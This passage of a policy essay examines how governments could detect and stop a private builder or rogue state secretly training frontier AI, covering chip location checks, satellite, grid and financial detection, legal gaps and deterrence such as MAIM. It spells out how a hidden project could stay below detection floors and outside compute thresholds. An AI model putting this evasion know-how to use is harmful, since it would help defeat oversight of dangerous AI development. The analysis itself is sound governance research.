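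McGuire concludes that leaving enforcement to private companies is risky. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had asked in his opening statement whether the public could trust such companies without perpetual oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit chips with a way to check whether they are still where they should be. It was not yet law in early December 2026. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that soon after Huang's testimony, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export controls in the annual defence bill. On December 8, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the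 House version contained the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

Even then, the requirement might not apply until late 2027. The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose between several methods, including inspections of data centres, written statements from companies and location signals from the chips.

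To use location signals, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance has an upper limit:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a request and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is further than that from Singapore, so a server in Singapore could rule out the chip being there. A slow connection makes this limit less useful. If chips on a remote island depend on a high-orbit satellite and the reply takes half a second, the limit is 75,000 kilometres, nearly twice the distance around the Earth. The operator would need a faster connection or a visit from an inspector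 to show where the chips are.

Location signals would help most against resale, because a chip sold for use in Malaysia could not convincingly signal that it was there if it were in Beijing. Better control of resale would reduce the supply for anyone whom reputable sellers had refused. Location signals would do little to stop a private builder who truthfully registers a site on an unrestricted island, although officials could look up the chips' recorded address if they became suspicious for another reason. The committee's text is aimed at chips illegally diverted to "destinations of concern", and it covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not apply to a builder in the United States.

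Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill requires periodic inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can prepare for the visit. The criticism is sensible, and the department could address it in its regulations.

Nvidia argued in 2025 that back doors or remote off switches in chips would help hackers. A single flaw could then disable data centres in many countries. This is a good argument against off switches, but a chip's location can be checked without one. The check does require a secret key and a connection to an outside server. Some customers with isolated networks would understandably refuse this, but inspectors could visit them instead.

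**Cost and feasibility.** In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer reporters' questions about it. Inspections would cost more than signals, but the chips are very expensive. If a yearly inspection of 1,000 H100s cost $50,000, an invented figure, that would be less than 0.2% of the chips' price.

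**Lost sales.** Opponents of the act, including the association, also fear that it will reduce exports. This fear has some basis, since Chinese regulators mentioned American proposals for tracking when they summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed security risks in one of its chips. But three technology companies told Congress, in a letter that Sputnik describes, that they expected reliable checks to speed up export approvals and open new markets. These companies develop location technology and admitted that they would benefit.

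Neither side has published good evidence about how location checks would affect sales. The risk of losing sales is probably greatest where Chinese chips are a realistic alternative. Elsewhere, a customer who dislikes the checks has few other suppliers of the most advanced chips, and the American ones would have to follow the same law.

### Screening by size and purpose

A rule on large chip purchases could cover private buyers whom current controls miss. Sellers would have to find out who controls the buyer, where the chips will go and how they will be used, and then report the order to a government. Anyone who resold the chips would have the same duties. The rule would extend the ownership checks exporters already make.

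How much work this involves depends on the size of the orders it covers. If sellers had sold all 20.2 million frontier chips in equal lots, they would have had to check this many orders:

| Chips in each order | Number of orders | Price of one order in H100s, at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 2,000 | $310 million |
| 1,000 | About 20,000 | $31 million |
| 16, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement | About 1.3 million | $500,000 |

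Real orders vary in size, so these figures are only rough. Checking every order of 10,000 chips would be a modest job for the industry, since each order sells for hundreds of millions of dollars. Checking every order of 16 would be far more work, and sellers would probably examine each one less carefully. A higher limit gives sellers more time to check each buyer but misses the small projects that cheaper training makes possible.

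Screening would expose a buyer whose money or business made no sense. It would be much less effective against someone who openly wanted to build advanced AI and could fund it, since the founders of xAI and Safe Superintelligence could truthfully have described themselves the same way. To refuse such a buyer, officials would need a standard for safe development, such as a requirement for outside testing or on-site inspectors. Without one, they would learn about the project but have no reason to stop the sale.

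The rule would also have to apply in every country with a large supply of chips. The United States can put some pressure on other countries through the November rule, which threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. China is the main difficulty, because it makes its own AI chips, and DeepSeek has already moved its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. McGuire says the Match Act, another part of the House defence bill, would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than its extreme ultraviolet ones. The ban might limit how many chips Chinese factories can make, but American officials would still have no say over who buys them.

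## Whether a project in a remote place could stay hidden

A builder who gets enough chips without appearing in anyone's sales records still needs a building, electricity, cooling, repair staff and money to run them. Investigators can look for each of these, but what they find depends heavily on the size of the project. Tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide almost anywhere, while a few hundred fit into an ordinary commercial building.

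### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They look for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land and finished the roof. The researchers can also estimate from the fans how much power the site can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

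On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the database consists mostly of American sites and favours large, recent ones. The researchers warn that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute.

They also usually know roughly where to look. They learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a report in The New York Times, so they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites by chance, as when they were looking for a Meta site in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. The builders of a secret project would not tell a newspaper about it, and the search area would be much larger than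 one county.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site analysts can reliably find by satellite is about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it recognisable. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

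The 10-megawatt floor comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. But the test used data centres that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

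The amount of compute that fits under a floor in megawatts also grows each year, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At those rates, 10 megawatts would power about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 then. That is growth by a factor of about 1.65 a year, close to the 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart give for AI chips in general.

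### How large the site would be

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a very large training run of 10^27 FLOP, spread over two years, would take about 20,000 H100s. Each chip uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60%. The site would therefore draw 32 megawatts, which is as much as 26,000 American homes use and three times the satellite detection floor.

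A tenth of that compute is 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2,000 chips and 3 megawatts. A faster run draws more power:

| Time to complete 10^26 FLOP | H100s | Power, including cooling | Compared with the 10-megawatt floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 15,000 | 23 megawatts | Above |
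| 4.5 months | 11,000 | 17 megawatts | Above |
| One year | 4,000 | 6 megawatts | Below |
| Two years | 2,000 | 3 megawatts | Below |

These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic. A builder who used slower 16-bit arithmetic throughout would need twice as many chips and twice the power, which would put the one-year run above the floor but still leave the two-year run below it.

Few builders would choose a two-year run today, though, because methods improve so quickly. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

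longest run in years = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. These factors are now about 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which gives 4.5 months. If an international halt reduced them to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, the result would be two years. A halt would therefore make long, small runs, which satellites are most likely to miss, more attractive to anyone who broke it. A builder who doesn't mind owning an outdated system could choose a long run even now.

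The power needed for a given capability is also falling quickly. If each year chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt and better algorithms cut the computation to a third, the power needed falls almost fivefold. A 100-day run that takes 23 megawatts this year would take about 5 megawatts next year. Satellites may therefore reveal a project that aims for the frontier, but investigators will need other evidence to find one that stays a year or two behind.

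Spreading a training run over many sites makes it even harder to detect, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that governments could still monitor such runs if they combined chip registers with informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

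### Electricity from the grid

Most data centres buy their electricity from a utility, which measures how much they use. Parshall examined whether those measurements could reveal undeclared AI sites in the United States, starting with sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, 16 chips draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 households, which practically rules out an ordinary home. But about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so electricity use alone would not identify the site.

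The pattern of use is more revealing. Utilities calculate a customer's load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A business that closes at night typically has a load factor (average power use divided by peak use) of about 0.5. Chips in a training run work around the clock, so theirs is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The sample was mostly university and public buildings, and the share may be higher among factories and cold stores. Even so, an inspector could visit every customer with such a steady load, which makes a site on its own meter fairly easy to find.

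A site behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find, because the utility sees only the combined load. Inspectors would have to visit buildings large enough to contain one. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could absorb the 3.3 megawatts that 2,048 chips need without an obvious change. To have a 95% chance of finding one such site within two years, inspectors would need 329 visits a year. If they overlooked the chips on half of their visits, they would need 1,525 visits a year, because they would have to visit every candidate several times.

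Far more places could host a small site, about 235,000 for one with 16 chips. Many of Parshall's scenarios require roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, already makes. Those scenarios generally involve a run spread across several small sites, where finding any one of them would expose the run. If there were only one 16-chip site in the country, inspectors would need about 112,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding it. Grid monitoring could therefore plausibly find a large training run, but it is poorly suited to finding someone who is retraining an open-weight model on a couple of servers.

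Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters, analysed the readings and later compared the power entering each local line with the amount its customers paid for. If a line carries 2,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters add up to 1,900 and normal losses account for 60, then 40 kilowatts are missing and an investigator can look for where they are going. BC Hydro reduced the theft by more than 80%.

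Comparing lines and meters explains only part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro did not begin connecting the necessary devices until late 2014. The method also detects only electricity that nobody pays for, and a rich builder would presumably pay the bill. BC Hydro had an obvious reason to search because it was losing about $100 million a year to theft. A utility has no such reason to investigate a large customer that pays on time, so a regulator would have to require the search.

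Privacy law could also hinder the use of electricity records to find a hidden project. Sacramento's municipal utility sent police lists of customers whose average electricity use exceeded a threshold, which eventually fell to about 3.8 kilowatts, and a digital rights group sued. Parshall sets such questions aside but points out that American courts protect businesses less than homes against searches.

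The United States government does not yet have full information even on data centres that operate openly. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration began a voluntary pilot survey of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around the capital, asking each about at least one data centre (EIA 2026). Kearney reported that the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, admitted the government lacks "a lot of visibility" into the industry. The agency's 2024 attempt to survey cryptocurrency mines was halted. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the agency plans a compulsory survey of data centres after the pilots. A compulsory survey would mainly help investigators rule out the sites they already know about.

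### A site with its own power

Parshall's study covers only sites connected to the grid. A builder on a remote island or in a desert would probably have to generate electricity on site, which would leave no utility readings to examine but would require fuel.

If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a rough estimate that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel every day. For 200,000 chips, it would be 20 trucks. The estimate is probably somewhat low. A large diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, and a big tanker carries about 40,000 litres. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw 16 megawatts, which works out at:

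16,000 kilowatts × 24 hours ÷ 4 = 96,000 litres a day

Running 2,000 chips for two years would take about 19,000 litres of fuel a day, or one tanker every two days, and 14 million litres in total. At a dollar a litre, the fuel would cost $14 million, compared with about $62 million for the chips. A billionaire could easily afford that, but the deliveries would be hard to hide. Drivers, dock workers and fuel companies would all know that fuel was arriving week after week at a place where nobody had needed much of it before.

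Other sources of power are also conspicuous. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their maximum output on average, so a steady 3.2 megawatts would take about 16 megawatts of panels, covering roughly 30 hectares, and a large bank of batteries. A new transmission line is visible for its entire length. Burying it costs much more, and the digging is also easy to see.

Outsiders have already caught an AI company with more generating equipment than it had declared. Aerial photographs published by the Southern Environmental Law Center in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, more than the company had applied for permission to run. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later used thermal drone footage to show turbines running at a related xAI power plant across the border in Mississippi. But both sites were publicly known and had neighbours who objected to the pollution,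 and journalists would not fly a drone over an island they had no reason to suspect.

Remoteness also makes a small data centre easier to spot. Small data centres are usually hard to pick out on satellite images because they resemble hospitals, hotels and offices. An uninhabited island has none of these, so even a modest building with chillers, generators and fuel tanks would look strange. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and the images are free. They show little detail, but Epoch AI uses them to spot newly cleared land. Construction is the most exposed stage, because ships or lorries have to bring in everything at once. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reached the same conclusion about data centres on the seabed in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

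The hypothetical builder might therefore do better in an industrial district than on an island. An island offers privacy from neighbours and perhaps a lenient government, but a project there is easier to notice from above and is protected mainly by the chance that nobody is looking.

A rogue government has more room to hide. It already owns military bases with power plants, fuel deliveries and guards, where one more building would attract little attention. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts. For this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. A government can also refuse investigators most of the evidence they could get about a private builder:

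| Evidence | Private builder in a country that cooperates | Rogue government on its own territory |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Available | Available |
| Drone and aircraft images | Available with permission to fly | The government can close its airspace |
| Electricity records | Available if a regulator asks the utility | The government controls the utility |
| Payments | Available from local and foreign banks | Mostly limited to payments abroad |
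| Staff and suppliers | Free to contact the authorities | May be unable to speak safely or leave |

If a government ran the project, other countries would depend much more on spies and intercepted communications to find it. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that American intelligence agencies search for foreign computing sites roughly as they track nuclear material. The agencies would combine intercepts and human sources with satellite and infrared images and estimates of how many chips each country has acquired.

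### Following the money

Financial intelligence means using payment records to find out what people are doing. In most countries, banks must report suspicious transactions to a government unit, which can compare the reports with company registers, customs declarations and tax files. An analyst might start with a company that has no known business and look at whom it pays, or start with a maker of large chillers or generators and look for customers with no declared data centre.

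Investigators could start with suppliers, because a data centre needs much more than AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites, then checking those sites with satellite images and inspections. A forum post, *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, proposes borrowing the methods that banks use against money laundering ("AML") and combining scattered records. Its author says acquaintances in Ukraine have built a tool that searches the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing power.

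These methods work better against a criminal group than against a billionaire. Banks look mainly for money that comes from crime or goes to people under sanctions. A billionaire's money may be entirely legal, and spending it on computers is not suspicious. The 2,000 chips in the two-year run cost less than 1% of the $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site, so the purchase would not stand out from the industry's ordinary spending. Financial intelligence would work much better if governments told banks and suppliers what to report, such as shipments of large cooling or power equipment to a place with no registered data centre.

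There is little evidence so far on whether such a project could stay hidden. Kazakhstan's Financial Monitoring Agency reported that it had stopped 106 cryptocurrency farms with more than 67,000 machines. Parshall calculates that the farms averaged about 236 kilowatts each, roughly what 145 H100s would draw with cooling. The involvement of a financial agency is encouraging, but the agency did not say how it found the farms, and 55 of them had closed voluntarily.

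### People who know about the site

A remote site needs visiting or resident staff. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, or one every three days for 2,000 chips. Teague and colleagues concluded that the need for such work was a severe obstacle to training a large model under the sea, because technicians must unplug and reconnect cables, clean optical fibres and replace parts. A builder on land can employ technicians, but they will know what kind of machines they are repairing, and so will electricians, internet suppliers and some of the people who put up the building.

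Evidence from electricity theft suggests that people notice much that instruments miss. In 2013, before most British homes had smart meters, five suppliers recorded where their leads on theft came from. Meter readers supplied 26% of the leads, outside sources such as tip-offs and the police 24%, and data analysis only 8%. Better data has probably raised the share from data analysis since then. In Spain, the electricity company Endesa made 17,500 inspections after tip-offs from the public and found more than 3,500 cases of theft, a success rate of about 20%, compared with about 17% for all its inspections in 2024. Tip-offs are useful, but most are wrong, so an agency that invites them needs enough staff to check them.

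Informants on a secret AI project would probably be fewer and better placed. A fuel driver can report that a site burns a lot of diesel, but only an insider can report that the owner has skipped safety tests or wants to build a weapon, and insiders need a safe way to come forward. If the owner sincerely believes the project is safe, the staff may believe it too and see nothing to report.

Several weak kinds of evidence can be strong together. Suppose that over two years satellite images have a 30% chance of exposing a project, payment records also have a 30% chance, and informants have a 40% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

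0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29

The authorities would then have a 71% chance of finding the project. These numbers are invented, and the real chances are unlikely to be independent. A government that shelters a project can both frighten the project's staff and block access to the country's banks. One lead can also produce others. A tip about an island gives an analyst a reason to buy detailed images of it, and the images may show equipment whose maker can name the buyer.

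Syria's secret nuclear reactor shows that identifying a project in a remote place can take years. Construction began around 2001 at a desert site near the Euphrates, and the reactor was nearly ready to operate when Israel bombed it in September 2007. American officials said in 2008 that satellite images had not been enough to establish what the building was for, and that photographs from inside had helped to identify it as a reactor.

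Photographs of an AI site would be less informative, because the racks of chips they showed could be training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Detailed measurements of power use can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but they don't reveal what the model is learning to do. To find that out, investigators would need access to the machines or help from someone who worked on them.

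## What the law could do about a private builder or a rogue government

Finding a project helps only if someone has the authority to stop it. Suppose a rich person buys chips and trains a large model for private use, with no revenue and no plan to release it. Because lawmakers wrote the main AI laws for companies that sell products, many of the duties begin with a sale, a release or a certain level of revenue, and would not apply to this project.

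Police could act without an AI law if they had evidence that the builder wanted a weapon. American federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so, and it also applies to Americans abroad. The gap in existing law mainly concerns reckless and sincere builders, who don't intend to make a weapon.

### Three laws and a builder with nothing to sell

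The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", a risk large enough to affect the Union as a whole. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). A steady 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP crosses it on the tenth day. A developer planning such a run would know this in advance, so the notice could fall due before the run began.

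It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers AI systems that a developer supplies "for own use in the Union", which seems to include private use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

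However, the Act exempts models that developers make and use only for scientific research. Pistillo would read this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On that reading, the exemption would cover small experimental models but not a huge training run meant to increase capability. A court might not accept the analogy. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, also points to an exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption is harder to get around because it covers the months when a government would most want to intervene.

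The European Commission's powers also work better against a developer that sells its model than against one that keeps it private. A 2026 Commission regulation covers its powers to evaluate models and request access to them, including their source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall achieves little if nobody else has the model, and the article contains no express power to halt training. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A builder with no turnover could therefore still owe €15 million, roughly a tenth of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs.

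*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It would not cover a builder who used no more compute than Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models. Above the threshold, the main duties fall on "large" developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. That figure includes the revenue of anyone who controls the developer and of any other company under the same control. The owner of a big supermarket chain would therefore count as large even if the AI project earned nothing. Someone who had sold the chain and lived on the proceeds might not, but the law doesn't define gross revenue, so a court might have to decide whether investment income counts.

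Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still report critical incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, but the law sets no fine for failing to report. The law also protects employees who manage catastrophic risks, whatever the developer's revenue, and they can go to court to enforce that protection. The legislature noted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

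New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It has the same compute and revenue tests, but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A large developer must first file a statement that, for a private company, names everyone who owns 5% or more. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a licence. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so not filing during a 100-day training run would add $100,000 in daily penalties to a bill of at least $190 million.

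| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties |
| Does internal use count? | Disputed | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Who can stop a run before it finishes? | Nobody, expressly | Nobody | Nobody |
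| Where the private builder falls outside | Probably during training, and if the model stays outside the EU | At or below 10^26 FLOP; above it, most duties if revenue is low | As in California, and if no part of the project is in New York |

Governments already regulate some dangerous possessions whether or not the owner sells anything. An American laboratory must register with the federal government before it can keep Ebola virus. A similar AI law could apply to anyone who controls more than a certain number of chips, require notice before a large training run, and let a court order the power cut off. A government could easily enforce such an order on its own territory, where it has police and can instruct the electricity company.

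### A voluntary accord and a power to block training

American federal policy relies on companies' voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

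Six powerful companies agreed under the accord to accept audits without waiting for Congress. The accord does not bind anyone else, and a private builder would have no reason to sign. Nvidia is the signatory most likely to deal with such a builder, so a promise about whom it will supply could matter more here than one about its own AI. Basu reports that the accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

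In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that when many people can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it.

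All three existing laws lack the power to block training. Amodei designed the proposal for frontier companies, though, and an evaluator can't work in a laboratory that the government doesn't know about. To cover a private builder, the law would also have to require builders to declare large training runs in advance. The penalty for hiding one would have to be severe, such as prison or the loss of the chips, because a person who can spend $190 million on a run can easily pay a $1 million fine.

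Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to hold back competitors. This is a danger if officials have wide discretion to decide which training is risky. The danger would be smaller if the law listed the grounds for blocking a training run and a judge had to approve the decision.

### Why compute thresholds lose their grip

Lawmakers would still have to decide which training runs a builder must declare. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explained in a 2025 article why the number of operations used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now get much of the improvement in their models in other ways.

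A law that adds up all the operations used to train a model counts pretraining and later training equally, even though some operations add far more capability than others. The later training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Together with more time to reason before answering, it raised the score on a set of very hard science questions from 48% to 77%. By one estimate, the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

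Some of the compute behind a model may also be missing from its total. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, most rules count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance and needed only 3% of the compute. If a developer could do equally well with a modern large model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the small one would take 6 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold. A model's abilities also depend on the tools its owner connects it to afterwards, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and adding these takes no training.

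A private builder can most easily stay below the thresholds by starting from somebody else's model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a builder downloaded it and added another 10^24, the total would be 4% of California's threshold and 40% of the EU's, even counting DeepSeek's own training.

Epoch AI's writers and their co-authors would still keep compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. The developers who use the most compute will probably keep producing the most capable models, so a threshold can still identify models that deserve a closer look. The article suggests adding capability tests, or regulating whole organisations instead of single models. For a private builder, a rule for organisations would have to be based on chips or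 research spending, because a revenue test would fail again.

### When another government shelters the project

A private builder could escape most of these laws by moving the project to a country willing to host it. The laws do even less about a government that builds the system itself. New York's definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental bodies, California leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. In either case, other governments would have to pressure the host country or act against the project directly.

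The mildest option is to persuade the host country to stop sheltering the project. A small country that shelters a billionaire's project probably does so for money or jobs, and richer countries could offer more. Paying one host might tempt others to look for a project to shelter, so it would work better to offer a lasting benefit, such as cheap access to safe AI services, to every country that joins an agreement. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, but the UN Security Council can impose obligations on all states. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires them to pass laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on dangerous AI would bind the host even if it had signed no treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

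Export controls on chips can stop the project from growing and make broken parts hard to replace, but they don't stop the builder from using chips that have already arrived.

**Sanctions.** Freezing assets may work better against a billionaire than against a government. A large private fortune usually consists of shares, property and bank accounts in countries that can seize them, and the builder needs that money for staff and electricity. In 2022, a group of Western governments and Japan froze over $30 billion from sanctioned Russians within about four months. Sanctions against governments often fail. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 uses of economic sanctions since the First World War and judged about a third at least partly successful. A pariah state is already under sanctions, so a few more would change little.

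**Inspection.** Inspectors could establish what the chips are doing, but the host has to let them in. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal strengthened the suspicion but didn't reveal what was at the sites. A host could also negotiate over the terms of a visit until a 100-day training run had finished.

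**Sabotage.** The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Around 2009, it damaged roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and its programme continued. The worm also spread to many computers outside Iran but did little damage there. Sabotage can delay a programme without killing anyone, but a state that conceals its part in an attack can't openly say what would make it stop.

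### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the threat of sabotage could prevent a race between great powers. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped deter nuclear war. If one power comes close to building a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Each power expects this and so has less reason to try to build one.

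Their ladder of escalation begins with spying and covert sabotage, then rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and how, to build large data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections that show which sites only serve ordinary customers. They estimate that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and it would offer limited protection because rivals could still recruit insiders or hack the site.

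MAIM depends on both sides having something to lose. Suppose a builder expects a gain of V if the project succeeds and a loss of L if somebody stops it, and the chance of being stopped is q. Going ahead looks worthwhile if:

(1 − q) × V > q × L

The threat therefore deters the builder only when q, the chance of being stopped, is greater than V ÷ (V + L), where V is the hoped-for gain and L is the loss if stopped. A great power that would lose nine times what it hoped to gain holds back once the chance of being stopped exceeds 10%, while a builder who would lose only a ninth of the hoped-for gain holds back only above 90%.

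A billionaire has a fortune and personal freedom to lose, so threats may work reasonably well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other countries have a 71% chance of finding the project and an 80% chance of disabling it once they do. They then have about a 57% chance of stopping it, which is enough to deter anyone who would lose at least three-quarters as much as they hope to gain. A sect that expects the world to end has much less to lose. A sincere builder who expects the system to cure every disease may think the gain outweighs almost any threat.

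A small state is in between. It may have no AI industry for rivals to damage, but it usually depends on trade, aid or a powerful ally. North Korea has already borne heavy sanctions for its weapons, and those weapons make other countries reluctant to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM needs rational actors. They write that clear threats deter little if rogue regimes or extremists acquire many chips, so they combine MAIM with chip controls.

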